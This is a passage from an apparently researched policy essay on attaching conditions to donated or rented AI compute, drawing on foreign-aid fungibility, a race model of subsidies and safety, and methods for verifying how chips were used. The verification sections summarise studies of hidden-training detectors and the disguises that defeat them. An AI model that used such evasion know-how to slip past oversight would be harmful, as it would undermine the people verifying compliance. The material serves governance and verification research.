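The third complaint is that donors serve their own interests. Svensson cites studies which found that almost half of the aid from rich countries was given without regard to poverty. Odedokun (2003), in *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements*, studied 22 donors over three decades and found that they paid out more of what they had pledged when the aid was tied, meaning that recipients had to spend it on the donor's own goods. Credits from a cloud company are much like tied aid.

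Safety is an especially convenient justification for a provider that has its own AI models. A limit on large training runs may protect the public, but it also protects the lead of any company that has already completed one. The recipient can't tell from the rule which purpose the provider had in mind. It could learn more from whether the provider follows the same rule. Heim and colleagues' proposal would require providers to do so, because cloud companies would have to count their own use like a customer's.

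### What carries over to compute

A cut-off switch is not enough by itself to overcome the sceptics' objection, because aid officials already had the power to stop paying. A licence that expires unless someone renews it is not enough either, because World Bank tranches also stayed unpaid until an official released them, and officials kept doing so.

A provider of compute often has a better reason to refuse, because it can rent the same chips to someone else. A provider with a queue of customers is in much the same position as a donor with Svensson's common pool. But a provider with idle chips is worse off than an aid agency, because it can't sell the unused hours later, while the agency may be able to spend leftover money next year.

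The provider can also react faster than a donor that has already paid. A cloud company that finds a breach on the second day of a month's rental can cut off access for the other 28 days. This reduces what a recipient can gain by breaking the terms and hoping for leniency.

Sympathy for the people a refusal would hurt depends on who they are. Few officials would feel obliged to rescue investors in a large AI company that had broken its terms. But a government that lends compute to hospitals for diagnosing patients would face the aid donor's full dilemma, because a refusal would hurt the patients.

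Most conditions on compute also require less of the recipient than conditions on aid did. A structural adjustment loan required a government to change how it ran the country, often over the objections of powerful interests at home. A condition on a rented cluster only rules out certain jobs on that cluster, which the recipient may be able to run elsewhere. Dollar and Svensson's findings therefore have little bearing on a university that gets free machine time for medical research. They apply much more directly to Belfield's proposed treaty, which would supply chips to countries that adopt safety standards. A government that didn't want those standards could promise to adopt them, take the chips and let enforcement lapse, as Kenya did with its agricultural reform.

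Rewarding results is easier to arrange with compute, because a provider can start with a small allocation and add to it if the results are good. UKRI already does something similar when it expects applicants for a large award to have proved their plans on a smaller one. But the provider has influence only while the recipient needs more compute, so a developer that has everything it wants after one large training run can ignore the provider's opinion of the results.

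## Whether restricted compute changes more than restricted money

A provider may still achieve nothing even if it enforces its conditions more firmly than aid donors did. A developer that receives compute for safety research can fully comply with the terms while moving its own chips from safety research to other work. The extent of this substitution, or fungibility, depends mainly on the size of the gift relative to the compute the recipient already has.

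### When a restriction makes a difference

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and devotes 20 per cent of whatever it has to safety work. A donor gives it another 10 units for safety only. The developer now has 110 units and wants to use 22 for safety and 88 for everything else. It can do so without breaking the condition by using the 10 donated units for safety, adding 12 of its own, and moving the other 8 units it previously used for safety to other projects. The donation therefore adds only 2 units of safety work, the same as an unrestricted gift would have added.

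The condition matters only if the gift is larger than the amount the developer would spend on safety anyway. With a gift of *G* units, that amount is 0.2 × (100 + *G*), so the condition binds when

*G* > 0.2 × (100 + *G*), or 0.8*G* > 20, or *G* > 25.

At 25 donated units, the developer does all its safety work on donated compute and uses its own 100 units for other things. It has none of its own compute left to move out of safety work, so each further donated unit adds a full unit of safety work.

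| Gift | Safety work if the gift is unrestricted | Safety work if the gift is for safety only | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The restriction binds when the gift makes up a larger share of the recipient's total resources than the recipient would choose to spend on safety. For a recipient with *R* units of its own that devotes a share *s* to safety, the threshold is a gift of *sR* / (1 − *s*). If a developer has 100 units of its own, it reaches the threshold at 5.3 units if it devotes 5 per cent to safety, and at 100 units if it devotes half.

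*Fungibility and the Choice of Aid Modalities* (Leiderer 2012) uses a formal model to reach a similar result for development aid. Donors often prefer to fund particular projects because they fear a government will misuse money paid into its treasury. But according to *The Fungibility Problem*, UNU-WIDER's summary of the work, project aid is harder to divert only if the country depends heavily on aid or cares little about the donor's goals.

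A restriction has the least effect on recipients that already share the donor's aims, so it does least for donors who follow the advice to look for such recipients. A donor that trusts a developer's priorities might as well drop the restriction and save both sides the paperwork.

Several small gifts can together exceed the threshold of 25 units. If three donors each give 10 units for safety, no single gift would bind, but the total of 30 would.

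A donor could also set a stronger condition by requiring the developer to keep spending 20 units of its own on safety and add the 10 donated units, which would produce 30 units of safety work instead of 22. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) explains why aid donors struggle to enforce such a rule. A government's income changes from year to year, so last year's budget is a poor guide to what it would have spent without the aid. Other donors also give money, some of which never enters the government's budget. The first problem would be extreme for AI developers because they grow so fast. If the developer's own compute doubled to 200 units, it would want to spend 42 of its 210 units on safety, and a requirement of 30 would have no effect.

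### How much recipients substitute in practice

Recipients may not treat a restricted gift like any other income, although the arithmetic assumes they do. Economists have observed a "flypaper effect", in which money tends to stay where the donor put it.

Feyzioglu and colleagues compared aid with government spending in developing countries between 1971 and 1990. In a sample of 38 countries, a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 33 cents, and the rest let governments collect less tax. In a smaller sample of 14 countries, a dollar of aid raised spending by 95 cents.

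They also estimated how governments in the 14 countries used low-interest loans for particular sectors, on a scale where 0 means the whole loan added to spending in its sector and 1 means the government treated it like cash. The estimate was 0.09 for transport and communications, 0.65 for energy and 1.08 for agriculture. They also count education among the sectors with substitution, but its estimates range from about −3 to 1.6 depending on the method, which is too wide a range to be useful. They found no evidence that governments diverted the loans to their armed forces.

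They are unsure why transport was different. One possible reason is that lenders often required the government to pay a large part of the cost. Another is that transport projects come in large pieces, which leaves a government little of its own spending to cut. The second reason might apply to compute, because a laboratory that could never afford a large cluster has none of its own to move to other work.

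Researchers have long disputed how far governments move their own money elsewhere when they receive health aid. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, found that for every dollar of health aid, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money to other priorities. Where non-governmental organisations received most of the aid, government health spending appeared to rise. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, defend an estimate of 46 cents from the same research, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents. Batniji and Bendavid had challenged the result, but withdrew their essay in *Retraction* (2012) after their corrected analysis showed an effect of similar size.

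A better objection is that aid spent outside the government's budget can look like displacement when none has occurred. If a donor builds a hospital itself and the government changes nothing, the government's health spending stays the same. A researcher who expected that spending to rise by the cost of the hospital would wrongly conclude that the government had moved its own money elsewhere. In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, Van de Sijpe (2013) therefore separated aid that appears in government budgets from aid that does not, and found that technical cooperation, which mostly bypasses the budget, displaced little or no government spending on health and education. According to *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a blog post from CSAE, an Oxford research centre, the same correction to Lu and colleagues' data often leaves only modest substitution or none.

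The most recent estimate is also fairly low. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid paid through a government rose by 1 per cent, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026 per cent the next year. At the average levels in their data, that is about 16 cents per dollar of aid. If the effect accumulates as their model implies, it would eventually reach about 50 cents. The effect disappeared when they measured spending per person, and they found no such effect for aid that bypassed the government.

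#### Gifts that nobody can spend on something else

Compute is more like a gift of goods than a grant of money. Devpolicy's *Maximising effectiveness of Gavi aid when less can mean more* (2015) makes the usual case for giving goods, using vaccines as an example. A vaccination grant may free up money for a road, but a government can't easily exchange vaccines for cash.

The record of Gavi, an international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, shows that this isn't enough. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2019), in *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates*, used the income limit for Gavi's support to estimate its effect on countries near that limit. Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for roughly 75 per cent of infants, yet vaccination rates rose by less than 10 percentage points. Governments would have vaccinated most of those children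 anyway, so the donated vaccine replaced their own efforts without their having to sell any of it.

Gavi's support seems to have raised coverage more for newer and more expensive vaccines. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015), an earlier version of the study, found large effects for two of them, though not in every statistical test. Shastry and Tortorice (2025), in *Effective Health Aid*, estimate that the support raised coverage by 2 to 5 percentage points across all vaccines and by 10 to 20 points for newer ones. The effect depended on whether the country would have bought the vaccine itself, and the effect of granting chip-hours probably depends on whether the recipient would have bought them anyway.

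### Money and compute compared

The table compares a cash grant with rented or lent compute. Most of compute's advantages weaken when the recipient has other chips or money to rent them.

| | Money | Rented or lent compute | If the recipient has other compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Buys anything | The provider can forbid resale and close the account | The recipient doesn't need to resell, because it can buy less of its own |
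| Storage | Keeps in a bank | An unused hour is lost | The recipient uses the donated hours first and saves its own money |
| Expiry | A grant may have a deadline | Credits and reservations end on a fixed date | As with storage |
| Metering | Receipts show purchases | The provider counts chip-hours itself | The count covers only the provider's chips |
| Withdrawal midway | The donor can hold back later instalments | The provider can stop a job while it is running | The recipient can resume from a saved copy elsewhere |
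| Wages | Pays them | Cannot pay them | Money the recipient had set aside for compute can pay wages |
| Dependence on one supplier | Low | High, if moving data and software is costly | Lower, because the recipient already works elsewhere |
| Price changes | Buys less when prices rise | A promise of chip-hours keeps its size, but dollar credits shrink | A price rise can make the restriction start to bind |

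The problem is clearest when the provider meters usage. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, 2,000 of which do safety research, and a provider lends it another 1,000 for safety research only. The developer still wants a fifth of its chips on safety research, so it uses the 1,000 borrowed chips and 1,200 of its own. The provider's meter correctly shows 1,000 chips doing safety research around the clock, but the loan has added only 200 chips to safety research and 800 to other work.

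The threat of withdrawal still has some force here. If the provider takes back its 1,000 chips, the developer loses the equivalent of a tenth of its original capacity, and most of the loss falls on the other work that the gift was indirectly supporting. The provider could use this threat better by offering the 1,000 chips only if the developer uses 3,000 chips in total for safety research. The developer would still have 8,000 for everything else, as many as before, so it would have little reason to refuse. However, the provider would have to check how the developer uses chips that the provider doesn't own.

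A price rise can change whether a restriction binds. Suppose the developer rents all its compute, can afford 100 units at today's price, and would use a fifth of its total for safety anyway. If a donor promises 20 more units for safety, the restriction has no effect, because the developer would have used 24 of its 120 units for safety. If the price then doubles, the developer's own money buys only 50 units. It would have chosen to use only 14 of its 70 units for safety, so the restriction now binds. If the donor had promised the same value in dollars, the gift would have shrunk to 10 units, less than the 12 the developer would have chosen, and the restriction would still have no effect. This would not happen to a developer that owns its chips.

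Conditions on compute are therefore strongest for a recipient that has no other compute and no money to rent it. Its *R* is zero, so even the smallest gift binds. The recipient can't continue a cancelled job elsewhere or spend the savings on wages, and the provider meters everything the recipient runs. A university group that gets time on a national research computer may be close to this position, while a large AI company is at the other extreme.

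Some recipients fall in between because their own compute is the wrong kind. A group with 500 scattered chips can't use them in place of a lent cluster of 5,000 chips with fast connections. If its safety project needs the cluster, the loan lets the group do work it otherwise couldn't. But if the project would run just as well on scattered chips, the group can run it on the cluster and use its own chips for something else.

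### Whether researchers would rather have cash

*Just Compute*, a proposal on an online forum for effective altruists, is a test case for whether donors should supply compute at all. It describes a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and lend them to academics and charities for socially useful research, including AI safety. Donors could earmark their gifts for particular fields. According to the proposal, the nonprofit would also slow the leading AI companies by buying some of the chips they would otherwise buy.

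One objection is that it is unclear why the same organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and vet applicants. Another is that researchers may have no reason to prefer credits to dollars, which they could spend on compute from any cloud company or on something else.

Compute credits have a different effect from cash only when the grant is large relative to the laboratory's budget. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million a year and spends 30 per cent of its budget on compute and the rest on staff and other costs. If it receives $200,000 in credits, it will want $360,000 of compute, so it adds $160,000 of its own money and moves the other $140,000 of its old compute budget to other costs. Cash would have led to the same result. Under the substitution formula, the results differ once the credits exceed 0.3 × $1 million / 0.7, or about $430,000. With $1 million in credits, the laboratory has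 $1 million for compute and $1 million for everything else, whereas with cash it would have chosen $600,000 and $1.4 million. It has $400,000 more compute than it wanted and can't hire the people to use it.

Credits are never better for the laboratory than cash of the same dollar value, and large amounts of credits are worse, so the case for supplying compute has to rest on something else.

One defence in the discussion is that chip-hours may be underpriced. If AI systems learned to automate valuable research, an hour on a chip would be worth far more, and a nonprofit that already owned chips would gain. Ordinary credits would not rise in value, because they are worth a fixed number of dollars. This is a reasonable bet, but the donor could lose it. A buyer who locked in the late 2023 rental price for H100s would have paid more than twice as much as one who waited until March 2026.

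The proposer concedes that running a data centre would probably involve too much overhead. The original reasons for owning chips were to guarantee supply and to take chips away from leading AI companies rather than other cloud customers. The second effect would be small. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 42,000 chips for a year, or 0.2 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Chipmakers might also produce more to meet the extra demand.

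The proposer is not worried that academics might prefer to spend the money on other things. A nonprofit that handles only compute is simpler to run and easy for donors to understand. In another reply, someone objects that donors would rather fund their favourite research than a mixture. Someone answers that most large donors lack the time or expertise to choose projects and would be glad to delegate.

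These are good reasons for the organisation and its donors, but they don't give a researcher who needs a research assistant a reason to prefer compute to cash. A lower price might give them one. In October 2026, smaller cloud companies rented out chips for less than half of AWS's price for reserved machines. If a nonprofit rented from them for academics who would otherwise use AWS, it could provide more than twice as much compute per dollar. It could also negotiate the lower price for everyone and let researchers choose between compute and cash.

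### When cheaper compute makes a race more dangerous

The analysis so far assumes that the recipient has no competitors. A gift to one developer also affects its rivals, who may cut back on safety to keep up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. In their model, recipients can use cheap compute as they like, so the results also apply to restricted gifts that are too small for the restrictions to change what recipients do.

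For each developer,

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute the developer uses for performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow as the developer adds compute. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If *θ* is zero, a more powerful system is no harder to make safe.

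The quantity *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. In the basic version, every developer can cause a disaster independently, and the chance *σ* that nobody does is the product of their separate chances. A developer's chance *q* of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all developers. Its expected payoff is

*u* = *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

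The prize for winning is 1, *d* is the developer's loss if a disaster happens, and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. Each developer chooses the amounts that are best for it given what the others choose.

#### The same price for everyone

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is smaller. Suppose the lower price leads a developer to buy *c* times as much compute for both safety and performance. The extra safety compute multiplies *s* by *c*^*α*, and the extra performance multiplies it by *c*^(−*θβ*). The combined factor is *c*^(*α* − *θβ*), which is greater than 1 only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*.

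Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the dividing line is *θ* = 1. A developer with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster buys four times as much compute. If *θ* is 0.5, its odds rise to 5.7 to 1, or an 85 per cent chance. If *θ* is 1.5, they fall to 2.8 to 1, or a 74 per cent chance. This example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues let developers change that split and found the same dividing line.

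They don't estimate *θ* for real AI systems, but they cite research finding that as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. They consider this a possible sign that cheaper compute could improve safety, though it is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Anyone who wants to subsidise compute for every developer in the name of safety is assuming that *θ* is low, and should justify that assumption.

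#### A lower price for one developer

A provider can instead subsidise compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy reduces the chance of a disaster almost to zero, as long as the developers would lose something in a disaster. Rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can spend its subsidised compute on safety instead of concentrating on performance. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the race continues and the favoured developer uses the subsidy to buy more performance.

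Which developer to favour also depends on *θ*. In one example, the first developer gets twice as much performance as the second from the same compute, and the provider charges the developer it favours half price. When *θ* is moderately high, it is best to favour the more productive developer, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on that developer. When *θ* is very high, it is best to offer no subsidy.

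Most surprisingly, in many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing a careful developer was worse for safety than giving the same subsidy to its less careful rival. Here, a more careful developer is one that expects to lose more from a disaster. The subsidy gives the careful developer an advantage, and the rival, which responds more strongly to competition, cuts its safety work to keep up.

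Suppose a careful developer has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has an 85 per cent chance, so the chance that neither causes one is 81 per cent. If the provider subsidises the careful developer, that developer's chance rises to 96 per cent, but the rival cuts corners and its chance falls to 80 per cent, which lowers the overall chance to 77 per cent. If the provider subsidises the rival instead, the rival has less need to cut corners and its chance rises to 88 per cent. The careful developer's chance falls to 94 per cent, and the overall chance is 83 per cent. These invented figures illustrate how a subsidy to the careful developer can improve its safety by less than it reduces the rival's.

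Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, favouring this developer over its rival is better when the rival is overconfident enough, but can be worse when the rival is only slightly overconfident. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that favouring the careful one is better.

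All these results depend on strong assumptions: compute is the only input, everyone knows everyone else's abilities and prices, developers choose once and can't leave the race, and the prize is fixed however good the winning system is. If developers valued performance for its own sake, even a very large subsidy might not push the risk close to zero. The results also don't apply to a developer that cares only about safety. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations directly, so they tested each claim by computer on many combinations of parameter values. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs.

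The model is therefore a poor guide to how large a subsidy should be. It is more useful as a warning that giving a modest amount of free compute to whichever developer looks slightly more responsible may be less safe than it seems.

### Paying for safety instead of compute

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work by the same three researchers, compares three alternatives. A third party can discount compute and other inputs for safety research only. It can subsidise everything a developer buys if an auditor certifies that the developer's plans meet a safety standard. Or it can offer no subsidy and penalise developers that fall short of the standard. Roughly speaking, all three promote safety better than compute that developers can use as they like. Certification and penalties can be much more effective than the safety-only discount, in both safety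 and cost.

Substitution helps to explain the ranking. A discount lowers the price of the next unit of safety work, which a fixed gift below the threshold doesn't do. If the developer with 100 units can get safety compute at half price and keeps spending 20 per cent of its budget on safety, it gets 40 units of safety work and has 80 left for everything else. The provider pays for 20 of the 40 safety units. A fixed gift of 20 units would produce only 24 units of safety work and 96 of other work. A discount has much the same effect as the matching requirements that may have kept transport loans in their sector.

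A certified subsidy sets a target for the developer's total safety, so moving chips from one project to another doesn't help the developer qualify. It also avoids the problem with favouring careful developers, because the provider doesn't have to guess who is more responsible. A developer qualifies only if it will meet the target after receiving the subsidy, so a careful developer that planned to spend the extra compute on performance could fail, and a reckless one could qualify by changing its plans.

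Developers might even welcome penalties. Each may prefer that everyone be careful but fear that a rival will cut corners. A penalty large enough to deter the rival makes it safer for the others to be careful. But the penalty has to apply to every serious competitor, and a cloud company can threaten only developers that need its machines.

A newer model also supports minimum standards, though for less extreme risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers an AI company that sells access to its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI company may spend too little on safety because the businesses get part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the company out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model in which weak rules backfired.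 The result covers accidents such as bad advice, not catastrophes. It also depends on the assumption that extra safety spending never makes the AI less useful, so it is of little use for analyzing a race in which safety and performance compete for the same chips.

The more effective policies are also harder to check. A safety-only discount requires someone to confirm that the discounted chips were used for safety research. A certificate or penalty requires an auditor to judge how safe the developer's systems will be, including those trained on chips from other sources.

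## Whether a provider can verify how its compute was used

Any condition on use, including a discount for safety research, requires someone to confirm how the compute was used. A provider can check some conditions against its own bills and others only by reading the recipient's code. It is fairly easy to establish who used the compute, and somewhat harder to establish where and how much. It is harder still to tell training from inference, then to find out which data and methods the recipient used, and hardest to establish what the work was for.

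### Who, where and how much

A weakness of identity checks is that customers can falsify much of the information a cloud company collects when they sign up, including billing and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues note that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients, and suggest a similar approach for customers with the means to hide their owners. They have not tested this idea on AI customers.

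A cloud company knows where its own machines are, and signal-delay checks can narrow down where a sold chip is if the chip responds. Finding an undeclared site is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a building with 10,000 H100s draws enough electricity for the power company to notice, but so do many other buildings, and 100 chips leave no recognisable trace. They propose combining power records with satellite images, because a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory, with inspectors to count them and cameras to show that nobody removes them. These inspections could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in.

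Providers can most reliably verify the quantity of compute. Customers can hardly alter the number of chips and hours on their bills, and multiplying both by the chips' top speed gives a ceiling on what they could have computed. For 10,000 chips over 30 days, at the speed assumed earlier, the ceiling is 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The recipient in that example gets 40 per cent of this. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so a cautious provider would calculate the ceiling from the speed of the fastest number format. If the ceiling is below a threshold, the customer cannot have crossed that threshold on that provider's machines, whatever it was running.

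### Training or inference

Large training runs look different from inference even to someone who cannot see the code. Heim and colleagues expect a training run to keep thousands of chips at a nearly constant load, move data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. Cloud companies told them in interviews that they often already collect such data on chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

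In 2024, there was little evidence that a provider could verify how its compute was used. Heim and colleagues cited software that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. Heim and colleagues also thought that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if every mistake could bring a customer to a regulator's attention.

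In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's built-in readings can show that it is being used for training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, correctly separated training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other jobs as training. A cloud company that checked 1,000 permitted jobs this way would get about 31 false alarms, which is acceptable for deciding which customers to question but not for cutting them off automatically.

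Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Each time, they tested the classifier on a family of disguises it had not seen. It caught at least 90 per cent of the training in 15 of the 20 families, but did much worse on the hardest ones. Detection stayed above 99 per cent when training ran on several chips at once, as all large training does. This is encouraging, but the tests used at most eight chips.

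#### When the owner controls the readings

These results help a cloud company more than a government inspector, because the owner of a machine can forge its built-in readings or replay old ones. Several researchers have therefore tried measuring electricity use from outside the machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Power dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's internal numbers, because the update mostly moves data instead of calculating. This dip makes training recognisable. They tried four ways of hiding the dip, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

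Scher and Thiergart had suggested a different approach, in which an inspector reads the code and records the power signature while the owner runs permitted work. The inspector then watches only the power and investigates any departure from the recording, without having to guess how somebody might disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within about three seconds.

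The recording is the weak point because if the owner secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor treats training as normal and later misses it without any sign of a fault. The inspector can test the monitor by running some known training, but Kimpson found that a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that runs alongside inference.

False alarms could also be a serious problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as they would during a large training run.

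A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power draw a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detect training with software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated the software. That disguise made the amount of work in each step vary enormously, and in small training tests it required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model.

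| Study | What it measured | Training without a disguise | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings on nine chip models | 98.2% of all jobs classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | 97% of all jobs classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | The same, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | At least 99.9% of samples flagged |
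| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data centre | At least 96% detected in five minutes | As little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

The last row uses simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. The two cable studies each used a single chip. None of these studies tested detection against a government that adjusted its disguise to the detector over several years. Still, the results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought a developer might pass training off as inference by making it about 20 per cent slower.

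*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers what an inspector could do if neither the chip nor the computer that controls it were trustworthy. It proposes running test calculations and measuring how long the chip and its memory take to respond, because other work slows them down. This method seems better suited to showing that a chip is busy than what it is doing.

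### Work split among several accounts

Heim and colleagues proposed recording the rate of compute use and comparing customer lists to catch developers who split a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns this proposal into a procedure.

Each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. If any of these is high, the provider marks the job as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs from 10^24 operations upwards, a hundredth of the old US reporting threshold, to catch the pieces of a larger run. The providers or a regulator then add up a customer's marked jobs, including those that ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the total is too large, someone investigates.

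The main argument is that disguising a job can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. The limits are meant to stretch a leading model's training over three years or more, by which time other developers would have overtaken it, but they are not expected to stop a patient developer altogether.

This is a reasoned argument rather than an experiment, and it depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that fewer than ten companies can host training on this scale and that they will pool their records. The spread of neoclouds makes this assumption less safe. The second is that identity checks will reveal when customers are linked, since nobody will add up the jobs of two customers who appear unrelated.

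Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their procedure would miss a training run split into simultaneous pieces that barely needed to communicate. Researchers had already cut communication about 500-fold for small models. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic in the largest runs, because ordinary training sends almost nothing out of the data centre.

### Which data and methods

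A provider cannot use any of these signals to verify a condition such as "do not train on virus genomes", because the chips do much the same arithmetic whatever the data represent. To check it, someone has to examine the training run itself or get reliable evidence about it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme for doing this without handing the developer's secrets to the inspectors. Later proposals still build on it. It works as follows:

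1. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory. It also stores a fingerprint of the copy that the owner cannot change. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in an innocent model just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints.
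4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching transcript. The two sides check, on computers they both trust, that training according to the transcript would have produced that piece of the model.
5. The inspectors compare the transcript with the rules, which might limit the number of operations or exclude certain data.

The chip-producing countries would also track who owns each chip, so that owners could not hide chips from the random selection.

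Inspectors would need to check few chips to catch a large training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, each of which saves a copy every ten days on average, and the rules limit training runs to 10^25 operations. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 76 chips a year gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. For a limit of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the size of the 2022 language model Chinchilla, the number rises to about 1,300. Smaller runs use fewer chips or finish sooner, so inspectors are less likely to pick a chip that holds evidence.

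The scheme has never been used. Shavit had no reliable way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme.

#### Repeating part of the work

Step 4 would take a great deal of compute if the inspectors repeated the whole run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that takes less. The inspectors start from one of the saved versions, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared data, and check whether they arrive at the next saved version.

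How much this proves depends on how many stretches the inspectors repeat. Suppose the developer has falsified 5 per cent of a transcript, and the inspectors detect every false stretch they repeat. Repeating ten random stretches then has a 40 per cent chance of catching the developer (1 − 0.95^10), and repeating 50 has a 92 per cent chance. This method is much less likely to catch a developer who adds a small amount of forbidden data at one point than one who invents an entire run.

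The method also needs a neutral cluster that both sides trust, which may be the hardest requirement for rival governments to meet. A cloud company and its customer could more easily agree on an auditor.

#### Six layers of verification

By 2025, researchers were trying to combine such checks so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers for overseeing the use of thousands of chips over several months.

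| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their own work | Insecure chips may need replacing, and a supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments, together with repeated samples of the declared work | Someone has to build the sensors and a trusted cluster |
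| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees' answers reveal inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers, if fully built, could verify compliance alone. It would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the known data centres did nothing else and that there are no hidden ones. FlexHEG devices belong to the network-tap layer.

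The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones need more research before they could withstand a determined government. An early agreement would therefore depend mostly on employees and spies. This would provide less assurance than six independent layers, because a small, loyal team could defeat the first two human layers together.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a similar list, because they think access can often replace technology. Inspectors who can read all the code on a cluster don't need a power classifier or a new chip. A provider that donates compute is in a good position to ask for this access, because a recipient that would rather keep its code private can decline the gift.

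### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can also try to show that a data centre had no time left for forbidden work. In compute accounting, they add up all the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose the recipient with 10,000 chips gives this account of its 30 days:

| Use | Chip-hours | How the inspectors checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 4,500,000 | Repeated random stretches |
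| Inference | 1,800,000 | Compared the power with a recorded signature |
| Idle or under repair | 540,000 | Read the power meter and repair records |
| Unaccounted for | 360,000 | |
| Total | 7,200,000 | |

The recipient has accounted for 95 per cent of its chip-hours. At the speed assumed throughout, the rest could supply

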